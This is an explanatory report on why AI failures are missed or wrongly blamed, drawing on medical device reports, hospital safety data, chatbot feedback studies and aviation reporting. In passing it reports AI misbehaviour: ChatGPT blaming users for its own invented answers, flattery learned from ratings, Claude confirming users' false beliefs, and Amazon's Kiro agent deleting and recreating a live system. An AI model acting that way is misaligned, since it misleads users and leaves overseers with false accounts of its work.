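Outsiders reveal most of the incidents that become public. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) traced who first disclosed 202 privacy and ethical incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC Repository. Victims and members of the public were the largest group, while developers and the organisations using the systems seldom disclosed incidents themselves. In four incidents, developers refused to correct false output and withheld details of their systems from government agencies.

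The sample contains only incidents that somebody made public, so it cannot show what share of known failures companies keep to themselves. It probably also underrepresents problems visible only from inside a company, as its researchers acknowledge. A company that said nothing may not have known about the failure, or may still have been establishing the facts when a journalist published the story.

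### Hospitals that admit their mistakes

Staying silent about harm may be a poor legal strategy, because some people sue when they cannot get an explanation any other way, and a prompt apology with an offer of money could cost less than years in court. Several US hospitals have tested this idea, including the University of Michigan's health system, which since 2001 has investigated harm to patients, told them what it found, and offered compensation if it was at fault.

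In *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010), Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before the programme began with those after it was fully in place. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75, and the hospital's average monthly liability costs fell by more than half.

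The programme may not have caused all of this, because the study had no comparison group and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan during the later years. The university employs its doctors and runs its own insurance, so it could admit fault and pay without persuading separate insurers. A hospital whose doctors each have their own insurer might find this much harder.

Kachalia and colleagues (2018) partly addressed this problem by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted such a programme with similar hospitals that had not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and liability trends worsened at none. This is weaker than the Michigan result, but it is still evidence against the fear that honesty will lead to many more claims.

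Neither study shows that staff reported more errors as a result. Claims can fall because hospitals treat patients better once those patients know that something has gone wrong, even if other failures remain hidden. In the US inspector general's review, hospitals told patients about only around a third of harm events, so disclosing every event could lead to claims from people who would otherwise never have known.

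An AI company that followed this example would take a larger risk than a hospital does. A hospital usually admits a mistake that harmed one known patient, whose losses it can estimate. A flaw in a chatbot may affect thousands of people whom the company cannot identify, and admitting it to one of them could help the others sue. The hospital results are therefore more relevant to a law firm or consultancy that has given one client a faulty document. The consultant's employer could explain the invented growth rate, correct the report and offer a refund without exposing itself to claims from anyone else.

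## How often is AI's part in a failure missed or wrongly blamed?

An employer that wants to be open about its mistakes may still not know that AI had a part in them. The consultant knew that the growth rate came from a chatbot. If it had come from an AI feature inside a spreadsheet program, the consultant might have taken it for a figure from a market database. The firm would then have named the wrong source in its apology without anyone hiding anything.

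Nobody has measured how often AI's part in a failure is missed or wrongly blamed across all uses of AI. The best evidence comes from medicine, where regulators and hospitals collect reports of many kinds of failure, and researchers can search these for cases that may involve AI. Many of the reports contain too little information to show whether AI contributed, and some that name an AI product describe problems with another cause.

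### How AI drops out of the record

Many people use AI without knowing it, because a vendor has added it to software they already had. In a discussion reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Nicoleta Economou, who leads AI governance at Duke Health, said that neither patients nor front-line staff may know when AI is influencing care. Raj Ratwani, a safety researcher at the hospital group MedStar Health, added that staff who do notice a problem may connect it with "something completely different".

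Even when everyone knows that AI was used, the person who approved its output may be recorded as the cause of a failure. Ratwani described simulations in which physicians replied to patients' messages using drafts written by AI. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. In a real clinic, the patient would receive a wrong answer from a doctor, and anyone who investigated would correctly record the doctor's mistake but leave out the AI's draft.

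If a reporting form has categories for falls and medication errors but no field for AI, AI will appear in the report only if the reporter thinks to mention it in the description. Some hospitals are adding such a field, but Economou said many settings still have no consistent way to link an event to a particular AI system.

Sometimes the evidence no longer exists. Suppose software drafts a doctor's note from the audio of a consultation but omits an allergy, and the hospital keeps only the version the doctor signed. Six months later, an investigator can see that the allergy is missing, but not whether the software left it out or the doctor deleted it. Running the software again may not help, because the vendor may have updated it. Such an omission is quite plausible. Ratwani said that MedStar's evaluations of this kind of software found several errors in each patient visit, including missing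 information.

Other errors are invisible in any single case, however good the records are. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If 100 patients are each given an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees only one of them has nothing to report.

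### Reports about medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers and hospitals to report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. In a 2024 paper in npj Digital Medicine, *Artificial Intelligence Related Safety Issues Associated With FDA Medical Device Reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues reviewed 429 such reports about devices that use AI. They judged 108 (25.2%) potentially related to the AI, while 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. AI may therefore have contributed to at most about 25% of the reports if it played no part in the unclear cases, and up to about 60% if it played a part in all of them.

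Babic and colleagues also found large gaps in 943 reports on AI-enabled devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. AI may not be the reason for these differences, because fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports. One of them is a blood sugar monitor that people use at home, and home users may leave more fields blank than hospitals do. Its manufacturer also told the FDA that some users did not respond when it tried to find out more.

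Studies that look for software faults find a smaller share than Handley and colleagues did. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, counts at least 1,401 FDA reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices that the agency lists as using AI. At least 115 (8%) mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an earlier analysis of 266 events. Of these, 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms, and 82% involved problems with acquiring the data the AI needed.

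These shares depend heavily on what researchers count as an AI problem. If software misses a tumour because the scan is blurred, one researcher may call it a data problem and another an AI error, but it is an AI-assisted failure either way. A report about an AI-enabled heart monitor, however, may concern a flat battery and have nothing to do with AI.

Most AI devices do not appear in the reports. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA had received 489 adverse event reports concerning only 36 devices, about 5% of those studied. The other devices may be safe or hardly used, or their errors may go unnoticed. Babic and colleagues suggest that doctors may also ignore an AI tool for sorting urgent cases if they find it unhelpful, and few people would think of reporting that as a malfunction. They add that a product with many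 reports may simply have a diligent manufacturer, much like Edmondson's more open hospital units.

### Why does Pennsylvania have so few reports?

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report even events that did no harm, so its records should be a better place to find AI errors that somebody caught in time. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counted 326,672 reports for that year and more than 5.8 million in the whole system. Only 4% of the 2025 reports described serious events.

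The Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that runs the system, examined a limited sample of reports involving AI. Its *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) gives no count, but says the agency had identified "very few" reports that describe AI as a cause or contributing factor. In most of the sample, AI had detected a problem or was being used to prevent one. For example, it had spotted findings on scans that a person had missed, or warned staff that a patient was about to get out of bed. In the few cases where AI contributed to the problem, it had misread an image, or a new program had sent staff so many notifications that they were slow to identify an urgent finding.

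Rebecca Jones, the agency's director of data science and research, similarly says in the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, "So far, we haven't received many reports involving AI." She says the few they do receive more often describe AI catching an error than causing one.

The balance between helpful and harmful reports is weak evidence that AI did little harm in Pennsylvania's hospitals, because AI's successes are much easier to recognise than its failures. If software flags a fracture that a radiologist overlooked, the report is likely to mention the software, because its alert is how the hospital learned of the error. If a radiologist accepts the software's wrong all-clear, though, the hospital may later record only a missed fracture. AI may still have done little harm, since many of the tools in the sample provide a second check on human work,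 and a tool that watches for falls can prevent some even if it misses others.

A lack of harm cannot fully explain the low number either, since hospitals there also have to report errors caught before reaching a patient. If AI drafts contain errors as often as Ratwani says, the system should hold many reports of staff correcting them. Jones suggests one reason it does not is that clinicians may see a poor recommendation as an expected part of working with AI, much as hospital staff saw complications as expected.

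The Patient Safety Authority acknowledges other reasons AI's part could go unnoticed. Its analysts may overlook a report that does not contain "AI" or the name of a product. Staff may not know that their software uses AI, and a doctor may follow a bad recommendation and nobody realizes until much later. The agency now asks hospitals to write "AI" in the report and to name the software.

Even specialists are often unsure whether they have encountered an AI error. In a 2026 survey by ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, most of the 124 respondents were leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. If all the unsure respondents had encountered one, the share would be 66%, and it could be higher still because some of those who answered no may have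 missed an error.

Nine percent of respondents, about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey cannot provide a rate of harm, because it counted respondents rather than patients or AI outputs, and people who had seen AI go wrong may have been keener to take part. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hospitals would readily notice most AI errors.

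Poor recognition therefore seems the better explanation for the small number of reports in Pennsylvania. AI may still injure few patients there, because the simulations and evaluations show that AI makes errors and that doctors miss them, but not how many of those errors harm patients.

### Blaming the nearest person

When a machine fails, the blame can fall on the person who approved or supervised its work, even if that person had only limited control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

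One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which involved automation but not AI. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and operators relied on another reading that misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Elish accepts that this made the accident worse. But newspapers blamed human error in their headlines, and gave much less prominence to the control room's poor design and to managers' failure to repair a recurring fault.

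The same could happen with AI. Elish notes that after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges. A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take too much of the blame, and sometimes operators deserve much of it. A lawyer who files a brief without reading the cases it cites, for example, has been careless whatever the software did. But the evidence becomes biased when a record has room for only one cause and lists the person's mistake instead of the AI's.

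Manufacturers often have the best information about what went wrong, but they also have an interest in the answer. Reuters found at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told the FDA that "user confusion" had caused some of the incidents. After reviewing all 16, it told Reuters that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the others involved the display of data, not the AI. It declined to explain fully what had happened in each case. If Medtronic is right, up to 15 of the reports wrongly blame the device for missing a rhythm or pause, but if it is wrong, its explanations could remove real AI failures from the count.

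Some users complain that the chatbot blames them. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum in the second half of 2025. One user wrote that ChatGPT, when challenged over made-up information, would apologise that the user had misunderstood. Another said that ChatGPT repeatedly sent them links to a mental health crisis line during an argument, and admitted a mistake only after they had shared screenshots with Google's Gemini to check who was right.

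The researchers could not check these stories, and they searched for posts about flattery and related behaviour, so the sample cannot show how common the problem is. But a user who believes such a reply has no reason to report an AI error. The developer who blamed users of AI companions for harmful replies may also have left those users with no reason to report one.

### Was Amazon's outage an AI failure?

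In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, stopped working. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, had been involved. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the system, and the outage lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported a second outage involving Amazon's AI tools.

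Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

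The two accounts of the December outage conflict less than they seem to. Amazon told the Financial Times it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so it accepts that they were involved. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but points out that an AI agent made this one. If Kiro deleted the system because somebody had given it too much access, the outage was both an AI-assisted failure and a user error.

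Neither account establishes whether AI made the outage more likely. That depends on whether an engineer with the same access would have deleted the system, and only Amazon has the records that might help answer this. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about access controls. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot judge how much of the event the sources saw.

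Databases still have to classify such events. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) lists the case as an AI incident and notes Amazon's denial. Its AI-generated summary describes "at least two outages" as fact, although Amazon disputes the second. It also calls Kiro's changes unauthorised, but The Decoder reported that engineers had allowed the tool to make them. Anyone counting AI agents that exceeded their permissions might wrongly include this case.

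### Blaming AI for something else

People can also gain from blaming AI. An employee may find it less embarrassing to say that the chatbot got a number wrong than to admit to a typing error. Some office workers in the Work AI Institute's survey admitted to blaming AI for their own mistakes. Blaming AI may also make a failure more newsworthy. A fault in a tool for tracking cloud spending, which affected one region and drew no complaints from customers, would hardly have made international news if the story had not involved AI. Nobody seems to have measured how often either motive leads to false blame.

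Device reports contain some clear examples of false blame, most of them apparently honest mistakes. Babic and colleagues found two deaths among their 943 reports, both of people who used the same blood sugar monitor. In one case the family later clarified that the death was unrelated to the device, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. Some of the monitor's reported malfunctions were user errors, such as using expired test strips. A researcher who counted only the category on each form would have attributed two deaths to AI-enabled devices, although the descriptions supported neither attribution.

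Another case is harder to classify. A patient got a negative result from a heart scan analysis by the company HeartFlow, then developed serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury but later concluded that an analyst had made the mistake, not the software. Babic and colleagues treat this as a wrongly classified report. They may well be right, but the conclusion came from the manufacturer. Even if the analyst did make a mistake, AI may have contributed, since the analyst could have been relying on the software's output.

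Lawsuits can attribute harm to AI before anyone has established the cause. Reuters describes the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The device had been on the market for about three years when its maker added AI in 2021, and in that time the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients who had strokes are suing and allege that the AI contributed.

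The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the injuries. Reuters does not give the number of operations in each period, and publicity about AI may have encouraged people to file reports. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong. The FDA also cautions that such reports cannot establish blame on their own, but Integra has not shown that the AI was harmless.

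Missed and false attributions partly cancel out in a total, so a poor record can look accurate. Suppose that 100 failures involved AI and investigators recognise its part in 40% of them. Investigators also wrongly blame AI for 2% of another 1,000 failures that did not involve it. The record then contains 40 true cases and 20 false ones, so the total is 40% too low and a third of the entries are false. The table shows the effect of changing one of these assumptions.

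| | True AI failures recognised | Other failures blamed on AI | Total recorded as AI | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 40 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 60 | 33% |
| Better recognition | 80 of 100 | 20 of 1,000 | 100 | 20% |
| More false blame | 40 of 100 | 60 of 1,000 | 100 | 60% |
| Fewer AI failures | 4 of 10 | 20 of 1,000 | 24 | 83% |

The total is exactly right in the second and third rows, but more than half of the entries in the third are false, so engineers who studied them to learn how AI fails would mostly be studying failures that AI didn't cause. The last row shows why false blame matters most where AI failures are rare. Investigators are no more likely to wrongly blame AI for any one failure than in the main example, but the record shows 2.4 times as many AI failures as there really were.

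An analyst who knew both error rates could correct the total. Let *R* be the number of failures recorded as AI, *T* the number of all failures, *s* the share of true AI failures that investigators recognise, and *f* the share of other failures that they wrongly blame on AI. The true number of AI failures, *A*, is then

*A* = (*R* − *fT*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the main example this gives (60 − 22)/(0.40 − 0.02), or 100. The result is very sensitive to *f*. Assuming a false-blame rate of 1% instead of 2% would raise the estimate to 126 AI failures, and assuming 3% would lower it to 73.

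To estimate both rates, researchers need to check failures that nobody has linked to AI as well as those that somebody has. A review of the 60 recorded cases could find the 20 in which AI was wrongly blamed, but the 60 missed AI failures are among the other 1,040. A random sample of 200 of those would contain about 12, but reviewers could recognise them only if the files held enough information. More than a third of the device reports that Handley and colleagues reviewed did not hold enough.

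## What do support tickets and user feedback leave out?

A company that runs a chatbot can keep a full record of what the system produced, the kind of record that reviewers of medical device reports often lacked. But the record doesn't show which answers were right or wrong, and staff can read only a tiny fraction of it. Companies therefore rely heavily on users to report problems.

### What reaches the provider

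Users can click a thumbs-down button, fill in a feedback form, open a support ticket or complain to a regulator. They can also argue with the chatbot or abandon the conversation, and both leave a trace in the provider's logs.

Few people use feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined a coding assistant that Google built for its own developers. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling roughly 36,000 turns. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), in 2% of the conversations. The researchers think users have little motivation to interrupt their work to rate responses.

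The wording of users' messages provides more information than the buttons. The researchers had a language model judge the tone of each message that followed an answer. It classed 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, over 13 times as many signals as the buttons produced. Its labels matched those of human reviewers in 75% of the cases they checked. But tone shows only whether the user was pleased, and Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that contains a subtle error. Abandoned conversations are even harder to interpret, because people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up.

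Very few complaints reach regulators. Gizmodo asked the US Federal Trade Commission for a year's complaints about ChatGPT, and there were 93. Some were about hard-to-cancel subscriptions or fake ChatGPT websites. Others described harm from bad instructions, including a sick dog and burning skin. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* reports roughly 200 complaints about major AI companies in an agency database. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots probably give millions of bad replies a year to people with suicidal thoughts, but few of those users would think of writing to a trade regulator.

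### Who complains

Even a user who notices a problem and blames the chatbot will usually find it easier to try another chatbot than to complain.

A complaint can also expose the person who makes it. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) asked 13 eBay users to try a feedback form. Many expected the company to receive their comments along with the AI's output and the exchange that led to the problem. Someone who asked a chatbot about a sexual problem or a gambling debt would therefore have to let a stranger read the question in order to complain about the answer. Most of the 13 were not very concerned about sending their user ID with their feedback, but they were imagining problems with shopping tools, where most people have little to hide.

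*Constraining Participation* (2024), which draws on a survey of ChatGPT users, suggests that the feedback buttons may appeal more to people who use the chatbot often and know something about AI. It also found that the interface did not let users change their feedback later. The consultant whose report included an invented growth rate discovered the error two days after sending it. If the consultant had given the draft a thumbs-up when it first appeared, it would have stayed on record as a success.

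### Failures that users never mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in conversations instead of waiting for users to report them. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote, without their names. They had language models label a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

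A failure counts as visible if the user noticed it and responded, for example by correcting the chatbot, showing frustration or repeating the request. It counts as invisible if the user did not notice it or did not react. A mixed conversation contains both kinds.

| | Conversations | Share of failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |
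| All with a failure | 62,557 | 100% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a company looking only for open signs of failure would catch 12% of cases. That is slightly too low, because it leaves out mixed conversations, where users objected to some failures but not others. With those included, the company could flag about 21% of the failed conversations, though it would miss some of the failures in the mixed ones.

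The 63% failure rate includes answers that were merely unhelpful, so it is not a rate of harm. In the most common pattern, the conversation ended without solving the user's problem. In another, the chatbot answered a question other than the one the user meant to ask, and neither side pointed this out. The consultant's case fits a third pattern, in which the chatbot confidently states something false and the user accepts it. All three patterns were more common than visible failure.

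Visible failures were especially associated with software development, where many users are experts and users can often tell when something does not work. A company that ranked its problems by complaints might therefore put coding near the top and overlook subjects where users cannot easily check the answer.

Many failures are invisible because the conversations are short. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message, so any objection they had to the answer is missing from the transcript. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

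Potts and Sudhof's figures imply that most of the invisible failures came from single-message conversations, although their paper says otherwise. Only about 37,000 conversations were longer, and 50% of the failures in those were invisible. Even if every longer conversation had failed, they would account for only about 18,500 of the 49,368 invisible failures, so at least 62% must come from single-message conversations. The 50% rate is a better guide to how often people let a failure pass while they are still talking to the chatbot, although those who keep talking may also be more willing to object.

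### How reliable are the labels?

To label the conversations, three language models first tagged each one with signals from a list of 63, such as a factual error or a correction by the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of these tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether there had been a failure and whether it was visible. GPT-5.4 repeated this second step on a sample of 10,000 conversations, and the two models agreed on 94% of the labels.

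The two models' final failure labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but both models could still be wrong. They worked from the same summaries, so their labels could match even where the tags were mistaken. Kappa for the tags was much lower, at 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. For the final labels, it was only 0.62 when the models judged the conversations directly.

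*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives a reason to doubt language models as judges. The researchers collected real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer. Models revised each answer once with the complaint and once without it, and the researchers selected cases in which only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem. Another model then compared the two revisions. It preferred the one that fixed the problem in 34% of cases when a large model had written them, and in 54% when a small one had.

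Those percentages are uncertain because human checks agreed only weakly with the labels showing which revisions had worked (a kappa of 0.24). In a cleaner experiment, the researchers had a model insert errors into good answers, so they knew what needed correcting. The judge preferred the corrected version in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. In another test, a model chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the error without help, but in only 72.2% when it could not. A language model searching old conversations may therefore miss some of the same errors that users missed, which would make the count of invisible failures too low.

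The count could also be too high. When a user leaves without comment, the model's judgment of whether the answer met their need is a guess. Someone who asked for ten birthday party ideas and got nine may have liked the second and closed the window, but a model that detects the missing idea records a failure. Only users know which errors mattered, and the study did not survey them.

The study also does not show that shame kept anyone quiet. It measured silence, and most of that silence may have come from users who did not recognize the error. Users who believed a false answer had nothing to conceal, and others were probably indifferent or in a hurry. Someone who noticed the error and felt foolish would leave the same transcript as someone who never noticed. WildChat is also poorly suited to studying embarrassment, because its users knew that others might read their conversations, and the researchers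 excluded conversations tagged as sexually explicit.

### Do newer models fail more visibly?

The chatbots in the sample ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now long out of date, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but the vast majority of the remaining failures were still labeled invisible.

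The second result means little because no user saw the new answers, so none could object to them. The fall in the failure rate is more informative, and it fits with how much the models have improved. But Opus 4.6 was now judging its own answers and those of similarly capable models, so it may have missed some errors. The test also could not cover problems that develop over a long conversation, such as a chatbot contradicting itself or repeating an answer the user has already rejected.

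Complaints could become a less reliable guide to trends in failures as models improve. If companies fix the obvious errors first, users will notice a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose failures fall from 400 to 100 per 1,000 conversations, while the share that users object to falls from 20% to 10%. Objections then fall from 80 to 10, and a company that counts them will conclude that failures fell by seven eighths when they fell by three quarters.

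### Skilled users object more often

In a follow-up, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined whether people who are good at using AI encounter different failures from everyone else. They had a language model rate the user's skill in each of about 21,000 conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. The table converts their percentages for the least and most skilled users into numbers per 1,000 conversations.

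| | Least skilled | Most skilled |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 240 | 640 |
| Visible failures | 29 | 378 |
| Invisible failures | 205 | 141 |
| Mixed | 6 | 121 |

The most skilled users had about 2.7 times as many failed conversations, largely because they attempted harder tasks, but 13 times as many visible failures. A provider that relied only on users' objections would hear mostly about its most skilled users' problems. Beginners had more invisible failures and may also be the least able to spot a wrong answer later.

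The contrast partly results from how the model rated skill. It treated refining and questioning answers as signs of skill, and passive acceptance as a sign of a lack of skill. Objecting to a bad answer therefore made a user more likely to be rated as skilled and also made the failure visible. The link between skill and visible failure remained after the researchers adjusted for conversation length and task difficulty, but that adjustment cannot remove the overlap between the two measures. The finding is still useful to a provider because it shows whose failures appear in the logs, whatever the reason.

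### Feedback forms without a place for harm

Users who want to report a problem may not find a suitable way to do it. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features, and eight had no way to give feedback on them. Some of the other 32 accepted feedback on their websites but not on mobile phones.

The forms always included options for poor output, such as irrelevant or inaccurate answers, but only sometimes offered one for harm, bias or offensive content. When they did, users might have to open another menu to reach it, or find a "Report" button elsewhere. Some labels, such as "overactive refusal", would mean little to most people.

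The tests with eBay users suggest that this design loses some of the most serious reports. Participants asked to imagine an unhelpful answer found thumbs-down the obvious choice. Some of those asked to imagine a potentially harmful answer initially ignored the thumbs, which they took for a simple vote, and searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Participants mostly understood "unsafe" to mean physical danger, and doubted that they could judge whether something broke privacy or copyright law. Thirteen participants are too few to show how common these reactions are, but all of them had agreed to spend an hour testing a form, so ordinary users would probably give up sooner.

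A company's statistics on harm depend partly on the options on its feedback form. If the only choices are "inaccurate", "irrelevant" and "other", dangerous medical advice from a chatbot will probably be recorded as "inaccurate". Adding an option for harm could make the recorded number of harmful answers rise from zero even though the product had not changed. Companies with different forms also cannot compare their totals.

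### How complaints teach people to stop complaining

Users who do find the right channel also learn from how the company responds. One of the 20 AI companion users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* described a companion on the app Nomi.AI that developed a sexual fetish without any prompting. The participant tried the company's support service and tricks from online forums, then deleted the companion after two or three weeks. The same participant, who recalled a lead developer blaming complainants, said the company also deleted negative posts and blocked people who were asking questions in good faith.

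Other participants had similar experiences. One received what they called a "wall of legalese" from a moderator at Replika, another companion app, who suggested they had probably tried to bypass its safety rules. Another filed a formal disability complaint against OpenAI and had not heard back after more than a month. A third left Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational when people posted about legitimate problems.

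These responses could discourage later reports. The person who complained learns that reporting is unpleasant and changes nothing, much like the hospital staff who expected blame and saw little improvement. Other users learn the same from reading the exchange. If the company then deletes the post, the next person with the problem may assume that only they have it and that they caused it.

This is an inference, because the researchers did not follow up with participants to see whether they reported less afterwards. Only a few of the 20 described such treatment, and all came from Reddit communities about AI companions, so the interviews cannot show how often it happens. A developer may sometimes be right that a user prompted the behaviour, but only the developer can easily check the logs.

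These users also risk scorn or harassment when they complain publicly, because many people look down on relationships with AI. One participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with a companion, deleted it within two hours because of harassment, and reported receiving death and rape threats. Shame and fear are much more plausible reasons for silence here than in a typical WildChat conversation about code or homework.

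Safety features can have a similar effect. The participant who complained about OpenAI said they felt "stigmatized just for having a feeling" when the chatbot switched to a safety response and its tone changed. Someone who reacts this way may stop mentioning distress to the chatbot, so the provider's logs would contain fewer signs of distress even if the person felt no better.

### When harmful conversations get good ratings

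Ratings can mislead in a worse way than missing feedback does, by making a harmful conversation look like a good one.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study done at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government was following them, or write every message a user sent to a romantic partner.

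The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. A conversation with this potential did not necessarily harm the user, and some people may reasonably want a chatbot to draft a difficult message for them.

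When there were signs that the problem had actually occurred, ratings were still above average for users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average for those who had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that was not really theirs. Users in the low-rating group often expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me" about a message that Claude had drafted. The researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so the low ratings are not surprising.

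People who hold a false belief do not know it is false, so they have no reason to click thumbs-down. In one group of about 50 cases, users came to believe in conspiracies and other distorted versions of reality. Some ended relationships or lost money as a result, yet most still held the belief. This is an extreme form of non-recognition, because users praise the responses that misled them.

A company that ranked these problems by their ratings would misjudge which is more common. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018%. The false beliefs were more than twice as common, but it was the actions that attracted poor ratings. Both figures are probably too low, since people may act on Claude's advice, regret it later and never return to say so.

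Each rating in the study applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who give ratings may also differ from those who do not. The results show that a thumbs-up is poor evidence that an answer did no harm, but they do not show that users generally prefer harmful answers.

Ratings can affect the models as well as the statistics, because companies can use them in training. Frik and colleagues report that a 2025 update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that OpenAI named a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one cause. A model trained to earn approval may learn to agree with users who are wrong, and their approval then hides the problem.

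This does not have to happen. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. But the test used 360 artificial prompts, and a scoring model that fails to penalise such replies does little to prevent them.

Ratings are also uncertain evidence of trends. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025. Claude may have become more likely to encourage such conversations, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. But the share could also have risen because better models made fewer basic errors, so users rated fewer conversations to complain about them. The researchers could not check the trend in ordinary conversations, because Anthropic keeps those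 for less time than rated ones.

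## Can confidential and near-miss reporting bring failures into view?

Users usually have to complain about a chatbot to the company that sells it, and workers usually have to admit an error to their employer, so whoever receives the report has something to lose. For 50 years, US aviation workers have been able to report their mistakes to an agency that cannot fire or fine them.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of a near miss that too few people heard about. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia in December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own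 pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and asked NASA to run it. The FAA recognised that people would be less likely to trust the programme because the FAA could punish them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. NASA began running the programme in April 1976.

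### What happens to a report

Take a pilot who climbs 500 feet above the assigned altitude, notices and descends again. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing* and the FAA's rules describe what happens if the pilot reports it:

1. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper. The top part, called the identification strip, contains the pilot's name and contact details.
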